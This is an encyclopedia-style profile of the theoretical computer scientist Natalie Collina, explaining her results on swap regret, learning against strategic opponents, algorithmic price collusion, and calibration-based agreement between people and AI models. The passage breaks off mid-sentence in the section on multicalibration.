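# Natalie Collina: career and research on learning, games and agreement

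## Who is Natalie Collina, and what does she study?

Natalie Collina is a theoretical computer scientist who works on machine learning and game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. She proves theorems about what happens when interactions are repeated, as when pricing programs compete in the same market every day, a doctor consults the same AI model about one patient after another, or a user repeatedly chooses among several AI advisers. She has shown that people and AI systems with different information can come to agree and that competition can make a set of imperfect advisers useful, but also that prices can rise above the competitive level without any agreement between sellers.

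Collina did her doctoral work at the University of Pennsylvania under Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, and an October 2026 paper lists her affiliation as MIT. In her entry in *SIGecom Job Market Candidate Profiles 2026*, a collection edited by Gkatzelis and Hartline (2025) for the economics-and-computation community, she divides her research into two lines. In the first, she studies when people and AI systems that learn from each other end up cooperating and when they end up colluding. In the second, she treats a learning algorithm as a commitment, because whoever deploys one has fixed in advance how it will react to everything an opponent might do.

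### Education and posts

She did her first research project in the summer of 2017, in an undergraduate research programme at the University of Maryland, where she worked with Jessica Abramson and Bill Gasarch on how to bet in the final round of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. For a junior project at Princeton, she used a SAT solver (a general program for satisfying logical constraints) to play the code-breaking game Mastermind more efficiently. She graduated from Princeton with an A.B., summa cum laude, in 2019. Matt Weinberg supervised her thesis, *The Complexity of Mechanism Design Approximation*, which won the prize for an outstanding senior thesis in computer science.

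Mechanism design is the study of how to set the rules of a market or auction so that self-interested participants produce the outcome the designer wants. Collina and Weinberg's paper on the subject, *On the (in)-approximability of Bayesian Mechanism Design for a Combinatorial Buyer*, appeared at the 2020 ACM Conference on Economics and Computation (EC), the main conference of the field. In it, a seller has m items and faces one buyer. The seller does not know what the buyer will pay, only a list of possible buyers and the probability of each, and wants the selling scheme with the highest expected revenue. Earlier work had solved this efficiently for simple buyers, such as those who value a bundle at the sum of its items. Collina and Weinberg showed that for a slightly richer class of buyers, for whom some items partly replace others, no efficient algorithm can guarantee much more than 1/m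 of the best possible revenue, under a standard assumption of complexity theory. The earlier algorithms had turned the revenue problem into a different optimization problem. The new proof goes in the other direction, showing that any good method for revenue would also solve that second problem, which is known to be intractable.

In the summer of 2019, Collina was an intern in the economics and computation group at Microsoft Research. In 2020, she and Nicole Immorlica, Kevin Leyton-Brown, Brendan Lucier and Neil Newman produced a paper on matching agents who arrive at random and may leave without notice. Waiting may bring an agent a better partner, but it risks the agent leaving unmatched. The paper's algorithm matches some types of agent at once and holds others back. It guarantees at least one eighth of the value that a planner who knew all arrivals and departures in advance could achieve.

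Collina then left research to work as a software engineer at Google from autumn 2019 to spring 2021, and started her doctorate at Penn in 2021, according to the curriculum vitae she had online in April 2026. At Penn, she co-founded the department's theory seminar and was head teaching assistant for courses on algorithms, algorithmic game theory and machine learning.

In the summer of 2025, Collina did a second Microsoft internship, in New England, with Aleksandrs Slivkins, who studies learning by trial and error. It led to *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026), a paper on why groups of self-interested users experiment too little. The machine learning conference ICML accepted it. Its main result appears below, after the definition of regret. The three also have a working paper with Immorlica and Lucier on how repeatedly retraining AI models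 can go wrong.

Collina looked for a faculty post during the 2025–2026 academic year. Gkatzelis and Hartline listed her among that year's 41 candidates, with a thesis titled *Learning and Strategic Interaction in Human–AI Systems* due in 2026. NYU's *Learning and Incentives in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), the announcement for a talk she gave in New York in April 2026, still described her as a doctoral student, as did Kearns on his research group's page as late as July 2026.

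*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how AI agents should communicate, lists her affiliation as MIT by October. None of these sources gives her title there, so she could be a professor, a postdoctoral researcher or a visitor. They also don't give the date of her degree or a finished dissertation. She probably left Penn in the summer or early autumn of 2026, but group pages are often out of date and she may have moved earlier.

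Her best-known awards are from EC 2025, where a paper on swap regret that she wrote with five co-authors won both Best Paper and Best Paper with a Student Lead Author. She held an IBM PhD Fellowship in 2024–2025, and MIT named her a Rising Star in electrical engineering and computer science in 2024. Roth also reports a best paper award at a 2026 ICLR workshop, for work on whether competition among AI providers can serve users with different values. Outside the field she is probably best known for a paper on algorithmic collusion that *Quanta* and *Wired* covered in 2025.

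### Co-authors, and why the order of names says little

Theoretical computer scientists usually list authors alphabetically, and Collina does so unless an asterisk marks the lead author. Her name therefore comes before Goel, Gupta, Roth and Shi, and first on most of the papers about agreement and about competing AI systems, but second on alphabetical papers with Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran. Outsiders can't tell who led the alphabetical papers. Collina is listed first on two of the papers she marks as ordered by contribution: one on strategies for finitely repeated games (2023), with Arunachaleswaran and Kearns, and one on breaking algorithmic collusion, with Arunachaleswaran and Meena Jagadeesan.

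Collina and Arunachaleswaran work together on learning algorithms that face strategic opponents. This work includes the 2023 paper, the prize-winning paper on swap regret and the collusion papers. Jon Schneider of Google Research is the third regular member of the group. Although Kearns was one of her two advisers, he co-authored only the 2023 paper.

Collina began working on agreement with Surbhi Goel, Varun Gupta and Roth. Their *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2025) is about how two parties can converge on a prediction by talking, without assuming that they started from the same probability distribution (a common prior). Goel is an assistant professor at Penn who, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community*, studies the theory of machine learning with a focus on making AI systems trustworthy. Gupta was a doctoral student in the same group and had already written with Collina and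 Roth about a principal who repeatedly chooses which of several contractors to hire. Kearns lists him as a postdoctoral researcher at the Vector Institute.

Mirah Shi, another of Kearns and Roth's doctoral students, joined the agreement work with its second paper. She is also a co-author, with Goel, Roth and Emily Ryu, of *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, which is about whether a user can do well by choosing among AI systems when none is fully aligned with them. Shi and Collina also wrote with Arunachaleswaran and Roth on the theory of calibrated forecasting.

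Roth is her one constant co-author, with at least fourteen joint papers across agreement, competition, collusion, contracts and forecasting. The newest entries on Roth's publication list include two papers with Collina, Jiuyao Lu and Georgy Noarov on multicalibration (calibration that must hold within many overlapping groups as well as overall), and a manuscript with Collina, Goel and Sikata Sengupta about when to let misaligned agents authorize actions.

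Alignment became part of this work fairly late. In the spring of 2025, Collina said she was interested in the strategic properties of learning algorithms and the incentives that arise when people deploy AI models repeatedly. She also had a working paper with Goel, Roth and Shi called *Competitive Persuasion Between AI Agents*. Within a year the same group, with Ryu, was writing about alignment through competition. Its tools had changed little. Persuasion, contracts and commitment are old topics in economics, and the group added the claim that a misaligned AI adviser is similar enough to a self-interested human one for the same mathematics to apply.

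### Peer review

Unlike in the rest of Collina's papers, the order of names is informative in one group. At ICML 2023, Buxin Su and Weijie Su, with Collina, Roth and others, ran an experiment in which 1,342 authors who had submitted several papers ranked them by quality, covering 2,592 submissions. Buxin Su was the lead author of the resulting article, *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, which the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* accepted as a discussion paper.

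The idea is that authors know things about their own papers that three hurried reviewers do not. To use that knowledge, the researchers applied Weijie Su's Isotonic Mechanism, which changes the reviewers' average scores as little as possible (in squared distance) to fit the author's ranking of their papers. If an author ranks paper X above paper Y, but the reviewers gave X a 5 and Y a 6, the mechanism moves both to 5.5. If the scores already agree with the ranking, they don't change. Under certain assumptions about what authors want, an author provably does best by ranking honestly.

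The adjusted scores were better than the raw scores at estimating the average score a paper would get from many reviewers. This comparison measures how well the method removes noise from reviewing, but it cannot show whether reviewers value the right things. The researchers were therefore cautious and proposed low-risk uses, such as helping senior organizers check the decisions of the people below them or choosing papers for awards.

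A follow-up study tracked the same submissions for more than a year and counted citations, which depend less on the reviewers' own opinions. Papers that their authors had ranked highest received about twice as many citations as those ranked lowest, and the authors' rankings predicted citations better than the review scores did. The result held after correcting for self-citation and for how early a paper had appeared online. It seems quite possible that part of the effect comes from authors promoting their favorite paper through talks and follow-up work, in which case the ranking would partly cause the citations it predicts. Collina lists the study as *How to Find Fantastic Papers*, again with Buxin Su as lead author. A third paper is about using the mechanism to recommend best paper awards.

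### The concepts her results depend on

A forecaster is calibrated if events forecast with probability p happen a fraction p of the time. If a forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain on each of ten days, the forecasts are calibrated if it rains on seven of them and too high if it rains on only four. Shi and colleagues define calibration formally for a choice among several actions. Among all cases in which an agent reports the same distribution, each action must be correct with the probability that distribution assigns to it.

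Calibration is a weaker property than accuracy. In a town where it rains on 70% of days, someone who forecasts a 70% chance of rain every morning without looking out of the window is perfectly calibrated. But others can take a calibrated forecast at face value, which is why calibration matters so much in the work on agreement.

A repeated game is the same strategic situation played many times, so that each player can react to what happened before. For example, two shops that set prices every morning are playing a repeated game. Theorists mostly judge how well a player has done by regret, which is how much more the player would have earned by playing the single best fixed action in every round, with everything else unchanged.

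Suppose a player chooses between two actions, A and B, for 100 rounds and picks each one 50 times. In every round, the chosen action yields 0 and the other yields 1. The player ends with 0, but always playing A would have yielded 50, as would always playing B, so the regret is 50.

Swap regret, a stricter measure, is how much more the player would have earned by replacing each action, wherever it was played, with the best substitute for it. In the example, the player would have earned 1 in every round by playing B wherever they had played A and A wherever they had played B, so the swap regret is 100. Swap regret is never smaller than ordinary regret, because replacing every action with a single one, such as A, is among the replacements it allows.

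With two actions, swap regret is at most twice ordinary regret, but with three, it can be large even when ordinary regret is zero. Suppose two players make the same choice in each of 90 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, with 30 rounds of each choice. Every round is a tie. If one of them had played only rock, they would have tied 30 rounds, lost 30 and won 30, for a total of zero, and the same is true of paper and scissors. Ordinary regret is therefore 0. But if that player had swapped each rock for paper, each paper for scissors and each scissors for rock, they would have won all 90 rounds. Swap regret counts these missed wins, so it can reveal a pattern that an observant opponent could exploit but that ordinary regret doesn't detect.

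A no-regret algorithm is a learning rule whose average regret per round goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. Total regret can keep growing, but more slowly than the number of rounds. If it grows like the square root of the number of rounds, it is around 100 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round. These algorithms have been known for decades, and some are only a few lines long.

Banihashem and colleagues find that when many people learn together, their total regret grows in proportion to time, which no-regret learning rules out. They study the multi-armed bandit, a repeated choice among options with unknown average payoffs, where one sees only the payoff of the option one picked. Each agent controls a short "episode" of consecutive choices, like a user who asks an AI system a few questions or makes a few purchases on a marketplace, and then the next agent takes over. An agent can benefit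 from experimenting within an episode, but the group as a whole still experiments too little.

A made-up example shows how. Option A is known to succeed half the time, every success rate from 0 to 1 seems equally likely for option B, and an episode lasts three rounds. The first agent tries B because a success would help it choose in later rounds. B fails, and its estimated success rate drops from 1/2 to 1/3. If the next agent tried B again, it would expect 1/6 fewer successes in that round than with A. The try would help only if B then succeeded twice in a row, which has a probability of 1/6 and would raise the estimate to 3/5, a gain of 1/10 in the one remaining round. The expected gain is therefore 1/60, a tenth of the expected loss. So the second agent chooses A, and so does every later agent, because no one learns anything new about B. If B actually succeeds 60% of the time, the first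 try had a 40% chance of failing, and after that failure the group permanently averages 0.1 fewer successes per round than it would with B.

Banihashem and colleagues prove that such failures are typical and do not depend on an unlucky choice of numbers. They occur even when agents care only about the best result in their episode, which gives them more reason to experiment than caring about the sum of their results does. A platform therefore cannot count on its users to discover what works, and has to arrange some of the experimenting itself.

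In that model the options have no interests of their own. Much of Collina's other work has an opponent who does, and there the basic model is the Stackelberg game, in which one side (the leader) commits to a strategy first and the other side (the follower) responds to it. Being tied down can be an advantage, as in this textbook case, where each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's:

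| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The leader does better playing Up than Down, whatever the follower does. If both choose at the same time, the leader plays Up, the follower expects this and plays Left, and the leader gets 1. If the leader can credibly commit to Down, the follower's best reply is Right, and the leader gets 2. Committing to a coin toss that slightly favours Down is even better, because Right is still the follower's best reply and the leader gets almost 2.5 on average.

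In a repeated game, a player can commit to an entire learning algorithm. Collina and her co-authors call this player the learner. The other player, the optimizer, knows the algorithm and plays the best response to it over all the rounds. A company that deploys a pricing program or an automated bidder is in the learner's position once its rivals have worked out how the program reacts.

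## What happens when a learning algorithm faces a strategic opponent?

A no-regret algorithm earns almost as much as the best fixed action would have earned, whatever the opponent plays. But this comparison treats the opponent's moves as given, and an optimizer who knows the algorithm can choose early moves for their effect on what the learner does later. In this made-up game, each cell gives the optimizer's payoff and then the learner's:

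| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer plays Up | 0, 0.1 | −1, 0 | 0, −1 |
| Optimizer plays Down | 0, −1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Suppose the learner always plays whichever action would have earned the most so far, which is roughly how many standard no-regret algorithms behave. The optimizer plays Up for 500 rounds and then Down for 500. The learner plays Left in the first half and earns 50. After 50 rounds of Down, Left no longer has the highest total, and the learner switches to Middle. Right would now earn 1 per round, but it would have lost 500 in the first half, so its total catches up only at the very end. The optimizer earns 1 in each of the last 450 rounds. With a fixed mix of Up and Down, the optimizer could not have averaged more than 0, because the learner would have settled on Middle only if Up came at least half the time.

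The learner ends with 0. Always playing Middle or always playing Right would also have earned 0, so it has no regret. But its swap regret is 450, because it would have earned that much more by playing Right whenever it played Middle. Braverman and colleagues proved in 2018 that an auctioneer can exploit the same weakness to take the entire value of the goods from a bidder who uses a standard learning algorithm.

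### Menus

In *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024) asked which algorithm a learner should commit to if it knows its own payoffs but not the optimizer's. Algorithms are hard to compare directly because each one specifies what to do after every possible history, so they replaced each algorithm with a simpler object called its menu.

A list of how often each pair of actions occurred in a game is enough to calculate either player's average payoff. In the example, the players chose Up and Left in 50% of rounds, Down and Left in 5%, and Down and Middle in 45%. If the players have m and n actions, the list has mn numbers. An algorithm's menu is the set of all such lists that an opponent can bring about in a long enough game, together with their weighted averages. By committing to an algorithm, the learner in effect lets the optimizer pick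 its favorite list from the menu.

A menu is a convex set because it includes all weighted averages of its items, and the three researchers worked out which convex sets are menus. For every mix of actions that the optimizer might play forever, the set must contain an outcome in which the optimizer plays that mix and the learner answers with some mix. This condition is necessary because the optimizer could play that way. Their proof that it is also sufficient uses Blackwell's approachability theorem of 1956, which gives conditions under which a player can steer a long-run average into a target set. One can therefore look for a convex set that meets the condition and has good properties, then build an algorithm with that menu, instead of searching through all possible algorithms.

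All no-swap-regret algorithms have the same menu, although some of them work very differently. This menu consists of the outcomes in which the learner best-responds to a fixed mix, and the averages of those outcomes. The menu of every other no-regret algorithm contains all of these outcomes and may contain others, such as the manipulated outcome in the example.

### Pareto-optimal algorithms

One algorithm Pareto-dominates another if it earns the learner at least as much against every possible optimizer and more against some, with an advantage that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. An algorithm is Pareto-optimal if no other algorithm dominates it. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues showed that Follow-the-Regularized-Leader, a popular family of no-regret algorithms, is not Pareto-optimal in large classes of games. The family includes Multiplicative Weights, which shifts probability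 towards actions that have done well. No-swap-regret algorithms are always Pareto-optimal.

The proof works by removing outcomes that are worst for the learner. Suppose the menu of a no-regret algorithm has finitely many corners, and the learner gets its minimum payoff at one of them. If the no-swap-regret menu lacks this corner, the learner can safely remove it. An optimizer who would have picked it must pick another outcome, which cannot be worse for the learner, and every other optimizer picks the same outcome as before. The smaller menu therefore dominates the larger one. In the example, the no-swap-regret menu lacks the manipulated outcome, which is a worst outcome because the learner earns 0 there and no opponent can hold a no-regret learner below 0 in that game.

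It remains to show that a menu without such extra worst outcomes is not dominated. The hard case is a rival menu with the same best and worst outcomes for the learner. If both menus are plotted with the learner's payoff on the horizontal axis and some optimizer's payoff on the vertical axis, their upper edges are two concave curves that start and end at the same points, so neither can be steeper than the other everywhere. Where the first curve is steeper, one can construct an optimizer whose payoff combines the two plotted payoffs and who picks a point further to the right from the first menu than from the second, so the learner does better with the first menu. Swapping the two menus gives another optimizer against whom the second menu is better, so neither dominates the other.

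However, Pareto-optimality is a fairly weak requirement. An algorithm that always plays the learner's action from the learner's favorite outcome is also Pareto-optimal. In the example, this means always playing Right, which loses 1 in every round against an opponent who plays Up. Protection against manipulation seems a better reason to choose a no-swap-regret algorithm, but Guruganesh and colleagues found contract problems in which both sides gain if the learner uses a manipulable algorithm.

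The theory also assumes that the optimizer knows the algorithm, plans over the whole game and sees the learner's probabilities as well as its moves. It ignores any gain or loss that becomes negligible per round in the long run. A shop that sets one price a day would need almost three years to play 1,000 rounds, and it may well change its software before then.

### Richer games and unknown opponents

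In the games so far, each player picks one action from a list. A bidder in an auction needs a plan for what to bid at each value the item might have to them, and a poker player needs a plan that covers every hand and every earlier bet. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025), which won both awards at EC 2025, extended the theory to two-player games of this kind.

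Swap regret is hard to define here because the same behavior can come from different mixtures of plans. Suppose a bidder values an item either highly or little, and bids aggressively half the time in either case. They might be mixing "always aggressive" with "always cautious", or "aggressive only when the value is high" with "aggressive only when it is low". Replacing "always aggressive" with a better plan changes the first mixture but not the second. Of the definitions researchers had proposed to deal with this, the strictest prevent manipulation but are probably intractable to satisfy. Efficient algorithms existed for weaker definitions, but without a clear guarantee against manipulation.

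The new definition, profile swap regret, uses only the average record of play, φ, which plays the role of the list of frequencies above. One writes φ as a weighted average of pairs of strategies (xₖ, yₖ), with weights λₖ, where xₖ belongs to the learner and yₖ to the optimizer. For each pair, Reg(xₖ, yₖ) is what the learner would gain by switching from xₖ to its best response to yₖ. There are usually many ways to break up φ, and the definition takes the one with the smallest total:

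ProfSwapReg(φ) = T × min Σₖ λₖ Reg(xₖ, yₖ)

If the result is zero, the record looks as though the learner had best-responded to one fixed strategy after another. The optimizer then earns no more than its Stackelberg value, the most it could get by committing to a single strategy.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that an algorithm is safe from manipulation in the long run exactly when its profile swap regret per round goes to zero. A short argument shows why this condition is necessary. The records with zero profile swap regret form a convex set, so if an opponent can produce a record outside the set, some hyperplane separates the two. An optimizer whose payoff increases in the direction from the set to the record then earns more from that record than from anything in the set, and therefore more than its Stackelberg value.

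Calculating the profile swap regret of a given record is NP-hard, even when the only complication is private information, but a polynomial-time algorithm can keep it to the order of √T over T rounds. The algorithm uses Blackwell's method to steer the record towards the zero-regret set. A recent technique called semi-separation lets it find good moves without measuring its regret exactly. It was the first efficient algorithm to guarantee that no opponent can gain much by manipulation in these games. It requires the learner to observe the optimizer's strategies. A learner that sees only what each of its own plans would have earned needs a stricter notion of regret, called polytope swap regret.

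A correlated equilibrium is a pattern of joint play that no player wants to depart from. In simpler games, it describes both what a mediator such as a traffic light can get players to do and what learning players end up doing by themselves. The paper also shows that in the richer games, learning can lead to outcomes that no mediator could implement.

A learner often knows something about its opponent, the optimizer. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) assumes the learner has an accurate list of the optimizer's possible payoff functions and the probability of each. The learner can then find the best no-regret algorithm in polynomial time. This algorithm offers each type of optimizer a suitable outcome and falls back on a no-swap-regret algorithm if the optimizer departs from the plan. Without the no-regret requirement, the paper's method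 is efficient only if the game or the list is small, and the paper gives evidence, though not a full proof, that the general problem is hard. There is still an efficient algorithm for a learner that wants to maximize its payoff against the worst type on the list.

Collina has also studied contracts, in which a principal pays an agent for results. *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents* (2023) studies a principal and an agent who share no beliefs about the events that affect their results. The principal bases the contract on forecasts and assumes only that the agent learns well enough to avoid regret. In *Repeated Contracting with Multiple Non-Myopic Agents* (2024), the principal chooses among several agents who plan ahead, using a monotone rule under which a good result never lowers an agent's chance of being hired later. If the agents do not react to one another, the principal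 does about as well as if it had guaranteed the best agent the job from the start.

### High prices without threats

Many economists define collusion as sellers keeping prices high by threatening to punish anyone who cuts theirs. Calvano and colleagues showed in simulations that simple learning programs can discover such threats by themselves. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) showed in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that allowing only programs that cannot make threats would not be enough to prevent high prices.

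In the main model, two sellers offer the same product, which costs nothing to make. The cheaper seller gets all the customers, and the two split the market if their prices are equal. Demand is fixed, so a monopolist would charge the most that customers will pay, say $100. If the sellers set prices only once, competition pushes the price almost to zero.

The first seller uses a no-regret algorithm. The second draws a random price each day from the same distribution. It cannot threaten the first seller, because its future prices don't depend on what the first seller does. Suppose it draws uniformly between $0 and $100. If the first seller charges $20, it makes the sale on 80% of days and averages $16 a day, and if it charges $80, it makes the sale on 20% of days and averages the same amount. Its best price is $50, which averages $25 a day, and a no-regret algorithm must end up near that price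 on almost all days. The second seller makes the sale on the other half of the days, at an average price of $25, and so earns $12.50 a day. Customers pay $37.50 on average, whereas competition would have pushed the price close to zero.

The second seller can do better with a different distribution. Suppose it picks prices between $36.80 and $100 at random, with a 36.8/p chance that its price is at least p dollars. The first seller then earns an average of $36.80 a day at any price in this range, so a tiny adjustment to the distribution can make just under $100 the first seller's best price. The second seller undercuts that price on about 63% of days, charging about $58 on average on those days. It also earns an average of $36.80 a day, and customers pay almost $74 on average.

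Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found this level, 2/e or about 74% of the monopoly price, in numerical calculations with up to 200 possible prices. They proved a much weaker general bound, which guarantees the second seller only 6/625 of the monopoly revenue, or about 1%. The bound is low because the proof uses rough estimates, as the uniform example shows. The theorem matters more for its scope, since it covers every no-regret algorithm and any second seller, however sophisticated, who earns at least as much as random pricing would. The first seller also profits, because if the second earns a lot, it must often have charged a high price, and the first would have regretted not undercutting it.

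If the first seller's algorithm has no swap regret, the two sellers can be in equilibrium, meaning that neither has a reason to switch algorithms. By the result on manipulation above, a fixed distribution is then the second seller's best reply among all possible algorithms. Against a fixed distribution, the first seller can do no better than to best-respond every day, which its algorithm soon does.

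Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) and Chassang and Ortner (2023) showed that prices fall to the competitive level when both sellers use no-swap-regret algorithms. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved the same for two sellers who both use common no-regret algorithms such as Multiplicative Weights. However, their bound on how long this takes grows like k to the power 3k for k possible prices, which is about 10⁷⁸ rounds for 20 prices. Prices may well fall much sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will within any realistic time.

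US courts have generally required an agreement before they find sellers liable for fixing prices. The equilibrium above involves neither an agreement nor a threat. Hartline's simple answer, reported in Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025), is to ban every pricing algorithm that can have swap regret. He and his colleagues can test for this without seeing the code. The second seller should fail the test. While its rival charged almost $100, it earned $36.80 a day, but it could have earned about $98 a day by always charging $98. This comparison holds the rival's prices fixed, though, and a real rival would have lowered its prices in response.

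That makes the second seller's regret poor evidence of wrongdoing. Roth told Quanta Magazine that "one way to have regret is just to be kind of dumb", which has not been illegal. Hartline accepts that his rule would not prevent all bad outcomes when algorithms compete with humans, but he doesn't count this scenario as collusion, because "collusion is a two-way thing". The dispute over the word has continued. The updated version of *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses "algorithmic collusion" for any prices above the competitive level, though it cites a 2026 paper by Hartline that describes some such cases as unilateral non-competitive behavior. Hartline's term seems more accurate, since one seller can produce the result alone, but the choice of term doesn't change what customers pay.

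### When a human sets prices by hand

With more than two sellers, no-regret pricing can have the opposite effect. In *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) studied N sellers whose AI agents play an equilibrium of the repeated game, possibly one with high prices. One seller then replaces its agent with a human who sets the price. They model the human as a no-regret player, who tries different prices and gradually shifts towards those that work.

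Suppose ten agents all charge $100 and share the market, so that each earns $10 a day. If anyone undercuts, the others charge $10 from then on. This threat is just strong enough to deter the agents, because one that undercuts gains once and can then earn no more than about $10 a day. A human who experiments with lower prices triggers the threat and learns to charge slightly less than $10, so the market price falls by 90%. The threats can be designed more carefully, so that only one agent responds and draws its prices from a distribution like the one above. The price after the human's arrival is then (ln N + 1)/N of the monopoly price, or about $33 with ten sellers and $5.60 with a hundred.

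No other threats can keep the price higher by more than a constant factor, provided that the seller switching to a human was earning no more than the median. With ten sellers, such a seller was earning less than $20 a day, because the total is at most $100. In equilibrium, it cannot gain much by switching, so the human would also earn little. A no-regret human who earns so little must be facing low prices most of the time, since otherwise they would have earned more by undercutting. With only two sellers, the formula gives 85% of the monopoly price, so this result is compatible with the earlier one.

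If the seller who switches is the most profitable one, however, the price can stay close to $100 no matter how many competitors there are. Collina and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators who audit for regret might learn more from the less profitable sellers. When two or more sellers switch, the long-run price has an upper limit that doesn't depend on which sellers they are or what the others do. If M sellers switch, the limit is M/e^(M−1) of the monopoly price, which is 74% for two, 9% for five and about 0.1% for ten.

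The model assumes that all products are identical, customers always buy the cheapest, and sellers have the same costs. The result for a single human also assumes that the agents stick to strategies they chose before the human arrived. If they can form a new equilibrium that takes the human into account, the price can stay near the monopoly level for any number of sellers. They no longer have to keep the human's profit low to deter anyone from switching, so they can leave prices high and let the human undercut them slightly. Agents that keep learning from recent sales would probably detect a human competitor, so this case may become the more realistic one. But the theorem only shows that such an equilibrium exists, and the agents would still have to find it.

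## How can a person and an AI reach agreement without a shared prior?

Unlike the rival sellers in the pricing models, the two parties in Collina's work on agreement share the goal of making an accurate prediction, but each has information the other lacks. In a typical example, a doctor and an AI model both estimate the chance that a treatment will work. The model has learned from far more patients than the doctor will ever see, but the doctor can notice how this patient reacts to touch, which is hard to record in a database. Since neither can share all of their information, they exchange estimates instead.

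### Aumann's theorem and its assumptions

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people must have the same estimate if they share a correct prior, update it perfectly by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of each other's estimates. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. The result holds even if they have seen different evidence.

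Suppose two forecasters both start from a 50% chance of rain. Each has an instrument that is right 80% of the time, and the instruments err independently. The first forecaster's instrument indicates rain, so she announces 80%. Her colleague's indicates dry weather, so he combines the two readings and announces 50%. If his instrument had also indicated rain, he would have announced 94%, so she can tell that it indicated dry weather, and she moves to 50% too.

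Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that two people who share a prior will, with probability at least 1 − δ, bring their estimates within ε of each other after on the order of 1/(ε²δ) messages, however complicated the prior is. To come within 10 percentage points in 90% of cases, they need on the order of 1,000 messages at worst.

A doctor and an AI model are unlikely to satisfy these assumptions. The forecaster could interpret "50%" only because she knew her colleague's prior and how reliable his instrument was, and a doctor and an AI model have no such common starting point. Perfect Bayesian reasoning is also intractable in general, because each party has to work out what evidence could have led the other to send the messages it did. Aaronson gave a procedure for simulating such a conversation, but the number of steps grows faster than exponentially in 1/ε, and each step requires a calculation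 that may be intractable.

### Calibration in place of a prior

In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) replaced both assumptions with a form of calibration. The paper appeared at STOC 2025, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, and an OpenAI Superalignment Fast Grant helped fund it.

In their protocol, the doctor and the model discuss one case a day. The model sends a prediction between 0 and 1, the doctor responds with a prediction, the model revises its own, and they continue taking turns until two consecutive predictions differ by less than ε. Both then learn the outcome. The theorem assumes nothing about where the cases come from, so it holds even if an adversary chooses them.

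The main requirement is conversation calibration, which is calibration that still holds when one also sorts the cases by what the other party said in the previous round. For the model, it means that in every odd round k after the first, and for every pair of values v and v′,

Σₜ 1[mₜ = v] · 1[hₜ = v′] · (v − yₜ) = 0

The sum covers the days on which the conversation reaches round k. On day t, mₜ is the model's prediction in that round, hₜ is the doctor's prediction in the round before, and yₜ is the outcome. Each bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. For example, on the days when the doctor said 40% and the model then predicted 70%, the treatment must work 70% of the time. The doctor must satisfy the same condition in even rounds. In practice, a small error is acceptable, and the other party's predictions can be grouped into narrow ranges instead of matched exactly.

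Under this condition, disagreements make the predictions more accurate on average. On the days in the example, the doctor's prediction of 40% has an average squared error of 0.30, and the model's prediction of 70% has an average squared error of 0.21. The difference, 0.09, is the square of the gap between the two predictions. In general, when one party's prediction differs from the other's last prediction by at least ε, the squared error on those days falls by at least ε² on average.

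While more than a fraction δ of all conversations are still going, each further round lowers the average error over all days by at least ε²δ. The average starts at 1 or less and cannot fall below 0, so there can be at most 1/(ε²δ) such rounds. The parties must therefore agree within that many rounds on all but a fraction δ of days, which matches Aaronson's bound. Long conversations are also worthwhile, because each extra round is guaranteed to improve accuracy.

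The guarantees are much weaker at realistic scales. With ε and δ both at 0.1, the limit is 1,000 rounds, far more messages than a doctor would exchange about one patient. The limit falls to 250 if the starting average squared error is 0.25, the error from always predicting 50%. Neither limit includes the error from imperfect calibration. If both parties use the paper's algorithm, making that error small enough takes on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³) days, or a billion in this example. Real conversations may well be far shorter, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

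### Turning any model into a conversation partner

Collina and colleagues can convert any existing model into one that satisfies its side of the condition. The converted model gives the original model's prediction in round 1. It then runs a separate copy of a simple calibration algorithm for each later round and each narrow range that the doctor's last prediction might fall into. If the doctor has just said 42%, the copy for that round and range supplies the reply, and it learns from the outcome at the end of the day.

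These copies use only past outcomes and the range of the doctor's last prediction, without going back to the patient's data. The method therefore works for any model, but in later rounds the system mainly learns how much to rely on the doctor's predictions.

The calibration algorithm comes from Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining 2√T+1 Distance to Calibration*. Distance to calibration is the total change needed to make a sequence of T forecasts perfectly calibrated. Qiao and Zheng (2024), in *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction*, had proved that a forecaster can keep it to the order of √T, but their method required solving an astronomically large problem. The new algorithm is based on a hypothetical rival who sees each outcome before choosing between two neighbouring points on a grid of m + 1 forecasts. This lets the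 rival keep the total bias at each point to at most 1. The real forecaster announces either point in advance and so stays within 1/m of the rival. Its distance to calibration is at most T/m + m + 1, which is 2√T + 1 for m = √T, or about 0.02 per forecast after 10,000 forecasts. Multicalibration, which also requires calibration within groups, is harder. In *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026), Collina and her co-authors proved that no algorithm can guarantee a total calibration error below the order of T^(2/3), even with only three groups, if membership can depend on the forecasts. Ordinary calibration algorithms can achieve a lower error. When groups depend only on the cases, the same bound holds up to logarithmic factors with a modest number of groups. That proof uses groups that force forecasts close to the true probabilities. If those probabilities take T^(1/3) values,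 each comes up T^(2/3) 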